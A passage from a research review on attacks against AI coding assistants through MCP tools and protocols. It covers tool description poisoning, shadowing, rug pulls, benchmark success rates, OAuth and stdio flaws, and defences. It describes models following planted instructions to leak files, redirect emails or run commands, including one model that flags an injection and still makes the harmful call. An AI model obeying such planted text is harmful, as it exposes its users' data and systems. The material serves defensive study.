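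The descriptions from all connected servers share one context, so a poisoned description can influence the model even if the model never calls that tool. In the login session, the description of a unit converter that the developer connected months ago and never uses could contain a false rule about what every pull request must include.

In all of Wang and colleagues' tests, a legitimate tool carries out the harmful action. They say an attacker would prefer this because calls to familiar tools look less suspicious, and because a permission system that restricts a new tool may already allow the trusted one to read files or send messages. Asking for approval the first time a tool runs doesn't protect against the poisoned tool, because it never runs.

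### Variants of the attack

The `add` tool is an example of description poisoning, the simplest variant. An attacker can also put the instruction in the parameter schema, in the text that explains a single argument. The model uses this text to fill in the call, so the text can request the data the attacker wants. A reviewer who reads only the main descriptions will miss the instruction.

Annotations can also carry an attacker's text if the host passes them to the model. They can also mislead the host directly. If a host skips approval for tools marked as read-only, a tool that deletes files can run without approval if it is falsely marked as read-only. The false mark contains no instruction for the model, so it falls outside the strict definition of tool poisoning.

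The attack on the email tool was shadowing in the stricter sense. The attacker needs to know or guess which other tools the victim has connected. Guessing is not hard for popular tools such as GitHub's.

Squatting relies on a tool's name. In *ETDI*, a proposal for securing tool definitions, Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025) imagine a malicious "SecureDocs Scanner" that copies the name, description, schema and supposed provider of a legitimate document scanner. The client may list both, or remove one as a duplicate and happen to keep the malicious one. The user's documents then go to the wrong company. Bhatt and colleagues call this tool poisoning, although the description may be identical to the legitimate tool's. A search for suspicious instructions would then find nothing, because the only false statement is about who provides the tool.

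### The rug pull as a gap between check and use

A rug pull exploits a kind of flaw already known in software security as time of check to time of use. In the classic case, a program correctly determines that a user may write to a file, but an attacker then replaces the file with a link to a protected one, and the program writes to the protected file. In a rug pull, a developer approves a harmless tool definition on Monday, the server returns a different one on Thursday, and the host still relies on Monday's approval.

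Invariant Labs compared the attack to malicious updates in package indexes such as PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes a flaw of this kind in Cursor, called MCPoison, which let attackers run code persistently through a poisoned MCP configuration after a single approval.

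Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and found the same weakness in permissions that outlast their task, files that change after an agent has read them, and tool registrations. In each case, the system treats authorisation as "checked once and trusted forever". According to Rashidi, researchers who study these races in agents and researchers who study MCP do not cite each other, although checking again immediately before use might help with both problems.

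Rashidi extends this argument to tool poisoning in general, which goes too far. A description that was malicious from the start was already malicious when it was first checked, so checking it again will probably give the same wrong answer. Huang and colleagues also stretch the term "rug pull" by applying it to hidden commands that activate after a certain number of uses. Those commands were present when the user approved the tool, so a careful reader could have found them then, but a program that only checks for changes would miss them.

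### Malicious code and hostile results

Suppose a tool has an accurate description, "formats source code", but its program also uploads every file it formats. The model made a sensible choice in using the tool and did not follow a planted instruction. The tool would have done the same harm if the developer had run it by hand. This is ordinary malware, and finding it requires code review or a sandbox. If the server is local, its code starts running when the client launches it, before the model has seen any tool. *SEAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on poisoning in long tasks, nevertheless includes research on malicious tool code in its survey of tool poisoning.

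In the GitHub issue attack, by contrast, a non-malicious server returned a stranger's instructions. Zhou and colleagues' definition of tool poisoning would include this case because it covers the content that tools return. Under the narrower definition, the attack is indirect prompt injection through a tool result, since the tool's metadata contained no malicious instructions.

Wang and colleagues provide some experimental support for distinguishing attacks in tool descriptions from attacks in tool results. They took hostile instructions from InjecAgent, a benchmark that plants them in tool results, and moved them into tool descriptions. On the model Qwen3-8b, these instructions succeeded in 0.1 per cent of cases with reasoning switched on and never with it off. Attacks written for descriptions succeeded in 41.8 per cent of cases with reasoning and 14.0 per cent without. Wang and colleagues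 suggest that a tool result has more influence because it is the newest text in the context, while a description is one of many static entries. The InjecAgent instructions also did not state a condition for acting on them, so the model had no occasion to do so.

*MCP-ITP* (2026), on the automated generation of poisoned tools, cites the same steep fall as a reason to treat tool poisoning as a separate and more difficult class of attack. The experiment shows only that wording has to suit its location, because it tested a single model and moved the instructions without rewriting them. It does not show that tool descriptions remain a weaker entry point than tool results once the attacker has adapted the wording.

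### The 2025 baseline

MCPTox was the first large measurement of tool poisoning. Wang and colleagues collected 353 real tools from 45 public MCP servers. For each test, they used language models to write a harmless user request and a poisoned tool, then reviewed both by hand. They put the poisoned tool's definition in the system prompt beside the server's real tools. They counted an attack as successful if the model requested a legitimate tool to carry out the planted action. They report 1,348 tests, although their breakdown adds up to 1,497.

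Across 20 model settings, the average success rate was 36.5 per cent, and the highest was 72.8 per cent, for OpenAI's o1-mini. The most effective attacks changed an argument in a call the user had asked for, such as the recipient of an email, and succeeded 46.7 per cent of the time. Attacks that added an unrelated call succeeded 36.7 per cent of the time when the user asked for the poisoned tool's advertised function, and 26.7 per cent when the tool was presented as a background process. A changed argument is probably harder for the model to detect because the call still matches the request.

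Models almost never recognised the attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3 per cent. Most unsuccessful attacks failed because the model ignored the planted instruction. In another 18.9 per cent of failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself, which Wang and colleagues counted as a failure because the attack was no longer stealthy. A developer would hardly consider that a successful defence, so the headline attack success rate understates how often the tool description influenced the model.

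Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models were often more vulnerable because they followed instructions better. Turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate for every Qwen3 model they tested, but the effect of size was less regular. With reasoning on, the rate was 41.8 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter model, 27.1 per cent for the 14-billion model and 58.5 per cent for the 32-billion model.

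### The same attack in seven products

MCPTox tested models through a standard MCP setup, without the approval dialogs and restrictions of a finished product. Huang and colleagues tested seven MCP clients in November 2025, most of them coding assistants. One of their four attacks was nearly the same as Invariant Labs' addition tool, but with a dummy file in place of the SSH key. The other three were attempts to log all tool use, to produce a link with a hidden destination, and to download and run a script.

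| Client | Read sensitive files | Log tool use | Create a phishing link | Run a remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |

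"Unsafe" means the attack finished undetected, and "partial" means it ran with warnings or limitations. Seven months after the original demonstration, Cursor still read the files and passed their contents to the addition tool without a warning.

The comparison does not separate the client's effect from the model's. Claude Desktop, Claude Code and Continue ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, Cline ran that model and a Grok model, and Cursor used its default selection. Huang and colleagues attribute several safe results to the model's refusal rather than to client controls. But Claude Code let the file attack run in part, while Claude Desktop stopped it with the same model, so the client may matter too. Huang and colleagues do not report success rates over repeated trials, so small differences between clients are hard to interpret.

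Claude Code and Gemini CLI are rated safe from phishing links because they run in a terminal, where the test produced no disguised link. Cursor and Cline ran the remote script "when explicitly instructed", so it is unclear how much the poisoned description contributed. The tested versions are also about a year old, so the table is more useful as evidence that the products differed than as a guide to which one to install now.

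Huang and colleagues also compared the clients' defensive features. Five of the seven clients did not check tool descriptions at all, and the other two checked them only partially. Only Cline prominently displayed all of a tool call's arguments. Huang and colleagues assessed sandboxing from documentation and did not test it in practice.

### Twelve frameworks and eighteen models

Shaikh and Montaruli ran a much larger test on 22–24 July 2026. They tested eleven frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents, rather than finished assistants, and used OpenAI's API without a framework as a baseline. A framework receives tool definitions from MCP servers and passes them to the model. If it filtered out poisoned descriptions, the same model should be safer when used through that framework.

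Each run used a legitimate MCP server, which could read and write files and make web requests, and a malicious one, which supplied the poisoned tools. Shaikh and Montaruli planted a file with a secret marker in the workspace and set up a third machine address, the canary, to act as the attacker's website. They combined 12 configurations, 18 models and 45 attack scenarios, for a total of 9,720 runs. Excluding errors and unsupported combinations, 2,113 of 9,215 attacks (22.9 per cent) succeeded. A second complete set of runs gave an overall rate within 0.1 percentage points of the first.

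#### Differences between models

Attack success rates varied most by model. Claude Fable 5 had the lowest rate, at 0.4 per cent, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 at 1.9. GPT-5.5 was at 12.4 per cent, and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 14.5. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick were at about 44 per cent, and Amazon Nova Pro had the highest rate, at 49.7.

Explicit refusals, rare in MCPTox, had become common in some models. Opus 4.8 cited the poisoned description in 223 refusals. But in four of its ten failures, Sonnet 5 described the poisoned text as a prompt injection and still made the harmful call.

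Anthropic's newer models were safer than its older ones, but Mistral's were not. The rate rose from 21.6 per cent for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7 per cent for Mistral Large 3. A recent release date or greater general capability therefore does not reliably indicate that a model is safer. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most plausible explanation is how much each developer invests in safety training, though they did not test this directly.

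A low rate can also have other causes. DeepSeek-R1 was among the most vulnerable models in MCPTox, at 70.9 per cent, but had a rate of only 3.6 per cent here. The two studies used different scenarios and definitions of success. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how well each model completed the same tasks without an attack. A model that handles tools badly will often fail to carry out the attacker's request too, so we cannot tell from these results whether a low rate reflects resistance or poor tool use.

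#### Differences between frameworks

Nine of the twelve configurations had success rates between 23.4 and 26.1 per cent. The differences among these nine could easily be due to chance (χ² = 3.30, p = 0.91), although Shaikh and Montaruli treat the test as descriptive because the runs were not independent. They also read the code and found that none of the frameworks inspected tool descriptions before passing them on.

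The three exceptions had mechanical causes. Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6 per cent because it does not allow two tools to have the same name, which stopped 250 runs before the model saw anything. Without those runs, its rate would be 25 per cent, close to the others. AG2's rate was 4.6 per cent because it rarely completed the outgoing call, even when the model had requested it. The rate for smolagents, which presents tools to the model as Python code, was 34.4 per cent. Shaikh and Montaruli suspect that safety training on ordinary tool definitions carries over poorly to that form.

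The conclusion that frameworks add no deliberate defence is well supported, but the choice of framework can still matter a great deal for a particular model. Although the nine configurations had similar averages, the rate for Llama 4 Maverick differed by 36.5 percentage points between the best and worst of them. Five frameworks would also have failed or dropped a definition when two tools had the same name. To make the test possible, Shaikh and Montaruli merged the tool lists themselves for these five and kept the malicious version, which may have removed some accidental protection.

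#### What counted as a success

Shaikh and Montaruli divided the successful attacks into three grades of evidence.

| Evidence | Runs | Share of successes | Share of all scored runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The canary received the secret | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| The canary received a request without the secret | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
| The agent made a harmful call, but nothing reached the canary | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |

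The share of verified thefts is small largely because of how the test was designed. In 1,067 of the runs in the last row, the model put the canary's address into a call to one of the malicious server's own tools, which recorded the call and returned a dummy answer without contacting the canary. In another 290, the model read a planted file, which needs no network connection. In the remaining 14, it used a tool that the scenario had forbidden.

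That 88 per cent of the successes may still include thefts, because in a real attack the operator of the malicious server would receive whatever the model put into a call to that server, as happened with `sidenote`. But the 1,067 calls count as successes because they contained the attacker's address, and some may have contained no secret. The true rate of theft is between the verified 2.8 per cent and the overall 22.9 per cent, but it cannot be determined from the published totals.

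### Scanning, signing and training

Shaikh and Montaruli wrote a simple scanner that checks tool descriptions when a server registers its tools. It looks for encoded text, descriptions longer than 500 characters, and instruction patterns such as a command followed by a tool name or web address. It rejected 20 of the 45 attack scenarios. It also flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions from public servers, a false positive rate of 7.2 per cent.

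The pattern check accounted for every detection. The check for encoded text looked for Base64 and hexadecimal, but the payloads used ROT13. Six of the nine false alarms were for descriptions that recommended another tool from the same server, which is useful advice but resembles shadowing. The 25 missed scenarios included payloads placed outside the description, written in another language or in invisible characters, or worded like a company policy. None of the scenarios was written to defeat this scanner, and an attacker with a copy could keep rewording a description until it passed. Attackers can also generate such descriptions automatically. Shaikh and Montaruli cite a success rate of 84.2 per cent for *MCP-ITP*, whose generated tools also evaded detection.

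Microsoft's *MCP03*, guidance on the tool poisoning entry in OWASP's list of MCP risks, recommends having a language model review tool descriptions. A model could interpret a foreign language or a false policy better than fixed pattern matching can, but an attacker may have written the description to deceive it. Microsoft also advises blocking MCP servers from connecting to unapproved destinations. This works whatever the description contains, but it would not have stopped the shadowed email tool, which sent the message through a service the user had approved.

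In the ETDI scheme, a tool's provider uses a private key to sign the tool's definition, which includes its name, description, schema, version and required permissions. The client verifies the signature, so an outsider without the key cannot impersonate the provider. When the user approves the tool, the client stores a hash (a short fingerprint) of the definition, and it asks for approval again if the version or content changes.

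A signature proves who wrote a description but doesn't show that it is harmless. An attacker can publish a tool under a new name and sign the poisoned text. ETDI also has difficulty with Bhatt and colleagues' own example of a rug pull. Their "Daily Wallpaper" tool keeps its name and version while its operator changes the code on the server to search the user's documents and upload financial files. They propose including a hash of the tool's programming interface in the definition, but the new code could do all this without changing the interface. Permission limits might stop it if the tool has to go through the host to reach the files, but a local server with the user's permissions can open them directly.

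Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge further drawbacks, including key management, repeated approval requests and the need for many providers to adopt the scheme. They do not report how many attacks it prevents. Invariant Labs proposed a simpler measure, storing a hash of each tool description and checking the description against it before use. This needs no cooperation from the server's author and would detect changes to the description, but not to the code. The hash has to persist between sessions because the frameworks Shaikh and Montaruli examined request the tool list at most once per session. None of those frameworks made this comparison.

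In these tests, training had the strongest association with resistance, but it is the hardest protection to guarantee. A provider can update a model without changing its name, and eight of the 18 model identifiers in the July test had no dated version. The scenarios also came from published attacks, so some models may have been trained on similar ones.

It is also uncertain how well the attack works in long sessions, because the July test gave each harness only one user request. Zhou and colleagues planted a description that told the model to call a malicious tool whenever a certain corrupted text appeared, then tested it at different points in a 20-round task. The attack worked less often as the context grew, even on models where it had worked early on. When they inserted the words "Given the corrupted text" at the start of the model's reasoning, the success rate on the small model Qwen-2.5-7B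 rose from zero to about 90 per cent even in the least favourable round. An attacker cannot normally write in the model's reasoning, so the researchers developed a search for trigger text that leads the model to produce similar words itself. The decline in long sessions therefore seems to come from the model losing track of the instruction, and an attacker can partly reverse it.

### Why the vendors rejected the reports

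Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations before publication, which rejected all five. LangChain replied that its library should pass on information exactly as the MCP server supplies it and was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". It also rejected another report that its library skipped the schema check on arguments for MCP tools, saying this behaviour was intended. In response to a report about rug pulls, the maintainers of the MCP software development kit said the host should protect against these by reviewing tool calls. They saw no value in relying on a change notification that the attacker controls.

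Microsoft replied that an attacker would already have to control the MCP server, and that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes such servers as trusted. AutoGen is a separate project from AG2, the related framework in the July test. Haystack's developer, deepset, took a similar view and expected users to vet outside servers as they would any other external service, but agreed to explain the risk more clearly in its documentation.

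Shaikh and Montaruli call this an accountability vacuum, since each organisation assigned the task to someone else. The vendors' argument is strongest for local servers. A developer who installs a malicious one has already run the attacker's code, so a poisoned description gives the attacker little more. The argument is much weaker for remote servers, whose operators have no direct access to the developer's files but can use a poisoned description to gain it. The kit's maintainers are right that a malicious server would not announce its own changes. But their alternative depends on the host showing the user what a call contains, and of the seven clients Huang and colleagues examined, only Cline did that well.

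## Exploiting the protocol between assistant and tools

A poisoned tool description reaches the model inside valid MCP messages. Other attacks depend on how clients and servers connect, authenticate or start a program. Many catalogues call all of these "protocol attacks", which obscures who could fix them. The protocol's maintainers can repair a weakness in the specification, but a fault in one program needs a patch from its developer. Neither fix prevents attacks in which a correctly working client and server deliver malicious text from a third party to the model.

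### Two tests for a protocol attack

These cases differ in whether the attack would still work if every program met all the specification's requirements and had no bugs, and in whether it would still work if the model never obeyed injected text.

The GitHub issue attack would work even if every program involved were free of bugs, because GitHub's server was right to return the issue. It would fail against a model that never followed planted instructions, so the attack depends on hostile text, which MCP only carried. A bug that lets a stranger run commands on a server can be exploited whatever the model does, until the developer fixes it. An attack that would work even with bug-free programs and a model that ignored planted instructions points to a weakness in the specification. If an attack needs both a bug and a model that follows planted instructions, a defender can stop it at either point.

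The test is less clear where the specification only recommends a behavior. A program can ignore a "SHOULD" and still conform, so people can reasonably disagree about whether the specification or the program is at fault.

### Missing and weak authentication

The first version of the specification, in November 2024, did not require remote servers to authenticate anyone. The March 2025 version introduced rules based on OAuth 2.1, a standard for giving a program limited access to an account without giving it the password. But *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) points out that the specification treats OAuth as optional. If a server exposes its tools without authentication, anyone who finds its address can send it `tools/call` requests directly, without going through an assistant or model.

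With OAuth, a client gains access in four steps.

1. The client registers with an authorisation server and states a redirect address, where it will receive the answer.
2. The client opens the user's browser at the authorisation server, where the user logs in and approves the request.
3. The authorisation server sends the browser to the redirect address with a short-lived code.
4. The client exchanges the code for an access token, which it attaches to its later requests.

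An additional check called PKCE protects the code. The client generates a secret before step 2, sends only a value derived from it, and reveals the secret in step 4, so someone who intercepts the code without the secret cannot use it.

Because MCP has so many clients, many servers let any program register itself automatically through dynamic client registration. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker can exploit this. The attacker registers a client with a redirect address they control and sends the victim a link to the genuine login page. When the victim logs in and approves the request, the authorisation server sends the authorisation code to the attacker. PKCE does not prevent this, because the attacker created the request and knows the secret. One affected server (CVE-2026-26390)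 gave coding tools access to an application's error reports.

This attack does not involve a model, and the server may be doing what open registration is meant to allow, so it is closer to a weakness in the specification than most attacks in this section.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that an attacker with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own. MCP servers are good candidates because many both decide which clients may connect and hold their own access to another service, such as GitHub.

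Suppose an MCP server uses a single GitHub client ID for all its clients. A developer approves access once, and a cookie in the browser records the approval. An attacker then registers a new client with the MCP server and sends the developer a link. When the developer opens it, GitHub recognises the cookie and the client ID, so it skips the approval page. The MCP server accepts GitHub's response and sends its own authorization code to the attacker's redirect address. According to spinchange, a set of notes on the official guidance, such servers must record consent separately for each client and accept only exact matches of the redirect address.

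The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a related mistake with tokens. An access token can name its audience, the service for which it is valid. An MCP server that does not check the audience may accept a token issued for another service. If it also forwards the token unchanged, the next service may wrongly treat the token as if the MCP server had already checked it.

Zhou and colleagues found seven servers that sent the final redirect address through the user's browser without protecting it against changes. An attacker could edit the address and receive the authorization code. On one of these servers, which managed database projects, the flaw allowed the attacker to take over an account. A server can avoid this by storing the address and sending only a random reference to it through the browser.

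### DNS rebinding and interception

Some developers run an MCP server over HTTP on their own computer, at an address that other machines cannot reach. An attacker can still reach the server through the developer's browser, using DNS rebinding. The developer opens a page on the attacker's domain, and the attacker then changes the domain's DNS record to 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself. The browser still treats the page and the new address as the same site, so a script on the page can send requests to the local server and read the replies. If the server requires no credentials, the script can call its tools.

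The server can prevent this by rejecting requests whose `Host` or `Origin` header contains an unexpected domain. A server that uses stdio is not exposed, because it has no network address.

Interception requires an attacker between the client and a remote server. Properly checked TLS encryption prevents it unless the attacker has compromised either end. *MCPSecBench* (2025) reports that protocol-side attacks succeeded every time on all three platforms tested, and attributes this to a critical gap in the specification, but it limits the finding to "specific conditions". Once an attacker can read and change an unencrypted connection, the attack is almost certain to succeed with any model. The 100 per cent success rate is therefore little evidence of how often real attackers get into that position.

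### Sessions and sampling

In older versions of MCP, an attacker who obtained a client's session identifier, perhaps from a log, could exploit a service that ran several copies of its server with a shared queue. The attacker could send a malicious event to one copy, and another copy might then deliver it to the legitimate client as a normal response. Servers could prevent this by checking the user's credentials on every request and tying each session to one user.

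Since the July 2026 version has no such identifier, a server that needs to keep state between calls can issue a handle, which the model passes back as a tool argument. The Model Context Protocol maintainers prefer this partly because the handle is visible to the model. But this also puts the handle in the same context as untrusted text, and an injected instruction might get the model to disclose it. A server that accepted the handle as proof of identity would bring back the old problem.

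*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026), a separate paper from their review, describes how a malicious server can label its prompt as a user message when it requests output from the host's model through sampling. None of the versions of Claude Desktop, Cursor and Continue they examined showed users which messages came from a server. In their tests, sampling attacks succeeded in 58.3 per cent of cases with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 71.4 per cent with GPT-4o and 72.1 per cent with Llama 3.1 70B.

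A careful host could display the origin of each message, but the specification did not require it. Under the new version, a server can request model output only in reply to a client's request. The client then repeats its original request and may attach the output. This gives the host a clear point at which to refuse, although the server still writes the prompt.

### CVE-2025-6514: a login address that runs a command

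The flaw in mcp-remote, a client package for connecting to remote MCP servers, is clearly an implementation fault. Shen and colleagues describe how a malicious server could run commands on the client's machine through the OAuth login.

1. The developer connects to a remote server through mcp-remote.
2. The client asks for the server's OAuth details, a stage called discovery.
3. The server returns an `authorization_endpoint`, which should be the address of a login page.
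4. The malicious server has put a command inside that address, and the client's handling of it causes the operating system to run the command.

The flaw gave a remote operator the same access as a malicious local server. Shen and colleagues estimate that it affected hundreds of thousands of developer environments. The attack did not need a tool description, and even the most cautious model could not have prevented it. A client that treated the address strictly as data would have been safe.

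Discovery can also expose a client's internal network. A malicious server can supply addresses that point to private machines, and the client may then contact them on the server's behalf. According to spinchange's summary, the official guidance requires clients to block private address ranges and use HTTPS for discovery.

### The dispute over launching commands through stdio

To start a local server, a client runs the command in its configuration, so anyone who can change that configuration can choose which program runs. *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, a 2026 report by OX Security, calls this a systemic vulnerability in Anthropic's official software development kits (SDKs) for MCP. ARMO, another security company, explains that the SDKs do not check whether the command starts an MCP server. If it starts something else, the client reports an error only after the command has run.

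OX Security lists ten affected products, though two share a CVE number. In seven of the products, users could supply the command through a web interface or a configuration entry, in some cases without logging in. The researchers also submitted a harmless test entry to 11 registries of MCP servers, and nine accepted it.

The case closest to everyday coding is a vulnerability in Windsurf, an AI code editor (CVE-2026-30615). *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, published by bdtechtalks, describes how a web page could carry hidden instructions for the assistant to add a dangerous command to the MCP configuration file. Windsurf saved the change and ran the command without asking the developer. OX Security says that Cursor, VS Code, Claude Code and Gemini CLI are also vulnerable, but that only the attack on Windsurf needed no user interaction. An attacker can also commit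 such a configuration to a repository.

Anthropic told OX Security that the behaviour was "expected" and declined to change the protocol, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed* also reports. OX Security says Anthropic considers the stdio design a secure default and expects developers to check any input that reaches it. LangChain and Microsoft also called the behaviour intentional. According to bdtechtalks, their main argument is that a universal standard should be flexible and not restrict what developers can run. The Model Context Protocol project's vulnerability policy also lists "stdio peer attacks" as intentional behaviour, but it treats injection bugs in the official SDKs as vulnerabilities.

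OX Security proposed four changes, which flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* lists in support of the critics:

- replace free-form commands with signed or declared manifests that say what may run;
- block high-risk programs by default;
- make developers switch on a "dangerous mode" before a command can contain variable arguments;
- have marketplaces require manifests signed by verified developers.

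The maintainers are right that a function for launching programs has to run what its caller specifies. A web application that lets strangers write the command is itself flawed, and the Windsurf attack needed both a model that followed the attacker's instructions and an editor that skipped approval. Blocking high-risk programs would also achieve less than OX Security suggests. In one of its ten cases, involving the agent framework Upsonic, the attack got past a list of permitted commands by passing arguments to `npx`, a program that many legitimate MCP servers use to start.

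Still, so many products made the same mistake that a safer default seems worth some loss of convenience. The opt-in for variable arguments looks the most useful of the four, because it would warn developers when they create the risk. OX Security's figures of 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances are weaker evidence. A download is exploitable only if an attacker can influence the configuration, and the totals do not measure how often that is possible.

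### How many servers are exposed

The widely cited figure that 40.55 per cent of remote MCP servers have no authentication comes from Zhou and colleagues. They collected 28,715 candidate addresses from FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected devices, then sent each address an MCP handshake and confirmed 7,973 live servers. In a manual check of 100 of these, 99 were MCP servers.

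Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55 per cent) exposed their tools without authentication, 2,428 used OAuth, and 2,312 used a fixed token or API key. Zhou and colleagues checked a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, but one gave access to more than 5,000 customer records from a company's internal system. The share of open servers is therefore a poor measure of the harm they could cause.

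Zhou and colleagues' finding that every OAuth server they tested had at least one flaw comes from a much smaller sample. They started with the 1,118 servers that advertised dynamic registration and had 119 left after removing duplicates and servers they could not test. Of these, 114 accepted any redirect address from an anonymous client, 81 did not enforce PKCE properly, and 72 did not show users the redirect address on the approval page. The result does not extend to OAuth servers without dynamic registration, which they did not test. They report 325 flaws in total, but their counts for the nine types add up to 335.

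Padilla went further and tested how servers behaved. In four scans between 15 and 24 July 2026, he searched 11 sources, including package registries and certificate logs, and confirmed 640 servers. He ran his full set of tests, excluding denial-of-service attacks, on 414 of them.

| Finding | Servers | Share of 414 |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication deficiency | 380 | 91.8% |
| Acceptance of malformed protocol messages | 52 | 12.6% |
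| Tool poisoning | 47 | 11.4% |
| Command injection | 38 | 9.2% |
| Schema bypass | 31 | 7.5% |
| Server-side request forgery | 29 | 7.0% |
| Manipulation of resource addresses | 24 | 5.8% |
| Prompt injection | 22 | 5.3% |
| Exposure of tokens | 18 | 4.3% |
| Supply chain indicators | 14 | 3.4% |

Server-side request forgery means making a server contact an address the attacker chooses. Most of the faults in the table are ordinary server bugs, which a perfect model would not prevent. The counts come largely from automated signals, and Padilla calls them estimates. Sixty-eight vulnerabilities passed his manual check.

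Padilla found that 91.8 per cent of the servers he audited lacked OAuth. His discussion calls these servers "unauthenticated", but some used fixed tokens or API keys. His sample also favours open servers, because he excluded those that rejected his probes. He reports for only one scan how many servers let anyone call their tools without credentials: 106 of 464 confirmed servers, or 22.8 per cent. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the closest equivalent to the 91.8 per cent is the 69.55 per cent of servers with either no authentication or a fixed credential. The two studies found and selected servers differently, so the gap between these figures is not evidence of a trend.

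Padilla also counted 687 tools that appeared to run shell commands and required no authentication. He identified them from their names, descriptions and parameters and sent only harmless test commands, so some may be more restricted than they look. In another case, he concluded that a server could reach its cloud provider's internal credential service because a request to that address took 11.9 seconds instead of 0.3. The delay suggests that the server tried to connect, but it could equally mean that the connection timed out, and he did not retrieve a reply.

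Of the servers Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 41.6 per cent were gone three days later. A developer who relies on a list of vetted server addresses would have to update it often. Neither survey covers stdio servers, which are invisible from the internet and may be most of the servers that coding assistants use.

### Does MCP make prompt injection more successful?

Maloyan and Namiot claim that MCP's architecture raises attack success by 23 to 41 per cent compared with equivalent integrations without MCP. They ran 847 attack scenarios on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, using five MCP servers. Their baseline gave the models the same tools as direct function calls, with the same malicious text, the same prompting strategy and similar delays.

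| Attack | Direct calls | MCP | Difference in percentage points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a resource | 31.2% | 47.8% | 16.6 | 53% |
| Manipulated tool response | 28.4% | 52.1% | 23.7 | 83% |
| Spread from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 41.6 | 211% |
| Sampling | Not tested | 67.2% | None | None |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 26.4 | 100% |

The claimed range of 23 to 41 matches two of the percentage-point differences but leaves out the smallest, 16.6. The relative increases are much larger than claimed. The overall row is also hard to interpret. The figure for direct calls is the simple average of the three rows above it, but the MCP figure, 52.8, is not the simple average of either the three comparable rows or all four. If 52.8 includes sampling, the two overall figures cover different sets of attacks.

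Keeping the tools and malicious text the same was a sensible design, but it does not explain why the model obeyed that text more often under MCP. If the text in the model's context was identical in both conditions, there is no obvious reason for the difference. Something in the context must have varied, perhaps the formatting or the way the host presented results. The experiment does not isolate it, so the cause could be the researchers' own test software rather than the specification.

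The largest difference is also hard to interpret, because direct function calls involve no servers and the paper doesn't explain what "spread from one server to another" meant in that condition. Tools from several suppliers can also share a context without MCP. Maloyan and Namiot found that success rose from 47.8 per cent with one server to 78.3 per cent with five, but they didn't compare this with giving a model the same number of tools directly.

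They also misread the specification in places. They analyse a "v1.0" of December 2024, although MCP versions have dates instead of numbers and the first is from November. They list sampling as a capability that servers declare, but clients declare it.

In the experiment, which used models that are now old, one MCP setup was easier to attack than one alternative, but this does not show that the protocol's design caused the difference.

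The paper's proposed remedy, AttestMCP, adds signed certificates, authenticated messages and a request for permission before data passes between servers. Maloyan and Namiot report that it cut the overall success rate of attacks from 52.8 to 12.4 per cent. They say it asks the user's permission by default, and in one of their tables 31.7 per cent of cross-server attacks succeeded under that setting. But their results for AttestMCP list 8.7 per cent, the rate for blocking such transfers entirely. Complete blocking also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 94.2 to 61.8 per cent, so the headline result may understate how much the protection interferes with ordinary work.

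### What later versions of the specification fixed

Most of the security changes since 2024 concern authentication. Zhou and colleagues give the history of the 2025 versions, and the changelog, Model Context Protocol (2026), covers the 2026 version.

| Version | Change | Weakness addressed |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 for HTTP, with PKCE required of clients | No standard login; theft of codes |
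| June 2025 | Tokens tied to a particular server, with audience checks | Reuse of a token at another service |
| November 2025 | Preference for client metadata published at a web address | Anonymous dynamic registration |
| July 2026 | Removal of sessions and of requests initiated by servers | Session hijacking; unprompted sampling |
| July 2026 | Checks on which authorisation server sent a code, and credentials tied to that server | Confusion between authorisation servers |

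The last row concerns clients that use several authorisation servers. A malicious server could trick a client into handing over a code issued by an honest one. Clients must now check the sender's identity if the response includes it, but the protection is incomplete because authorisation servers are only advised to include it.

The July 2026 version also requires HTTP clients to repeat the method and tool name in headers, so that a gateway can authorise a request without reading its body. This creates a new risk, because the gateway could approve a harmless tool named in the header while the server runs a different one named in the body. The specification defines an error for mismatched headers, but this only helps if the server compares the headers with the body.

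Some weaknesses will remain for a while. Sampling is deprecated but still works, and dynamic registration, also deprecated, remains available for authorisation servers that do not support its replacement. The changelog lists no new limit on the commands a client may launch through stdio.

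## Attacks through repositories, instruction files and skills

An attacker can steer a coding assistant without using an MCP server, because much of what the assistant reads comes from the repository. Vendors intend the assistant to obey instruction files and skills, but to treat code comments, issues, READMEs and web pages mainly as information. Settings files don't guide the model, but the program around it uses them to decide which actions need the developer's approval. A planted instruction needs the least disguise in an instruction file, because readers expect to find commands there.

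### Instruction files

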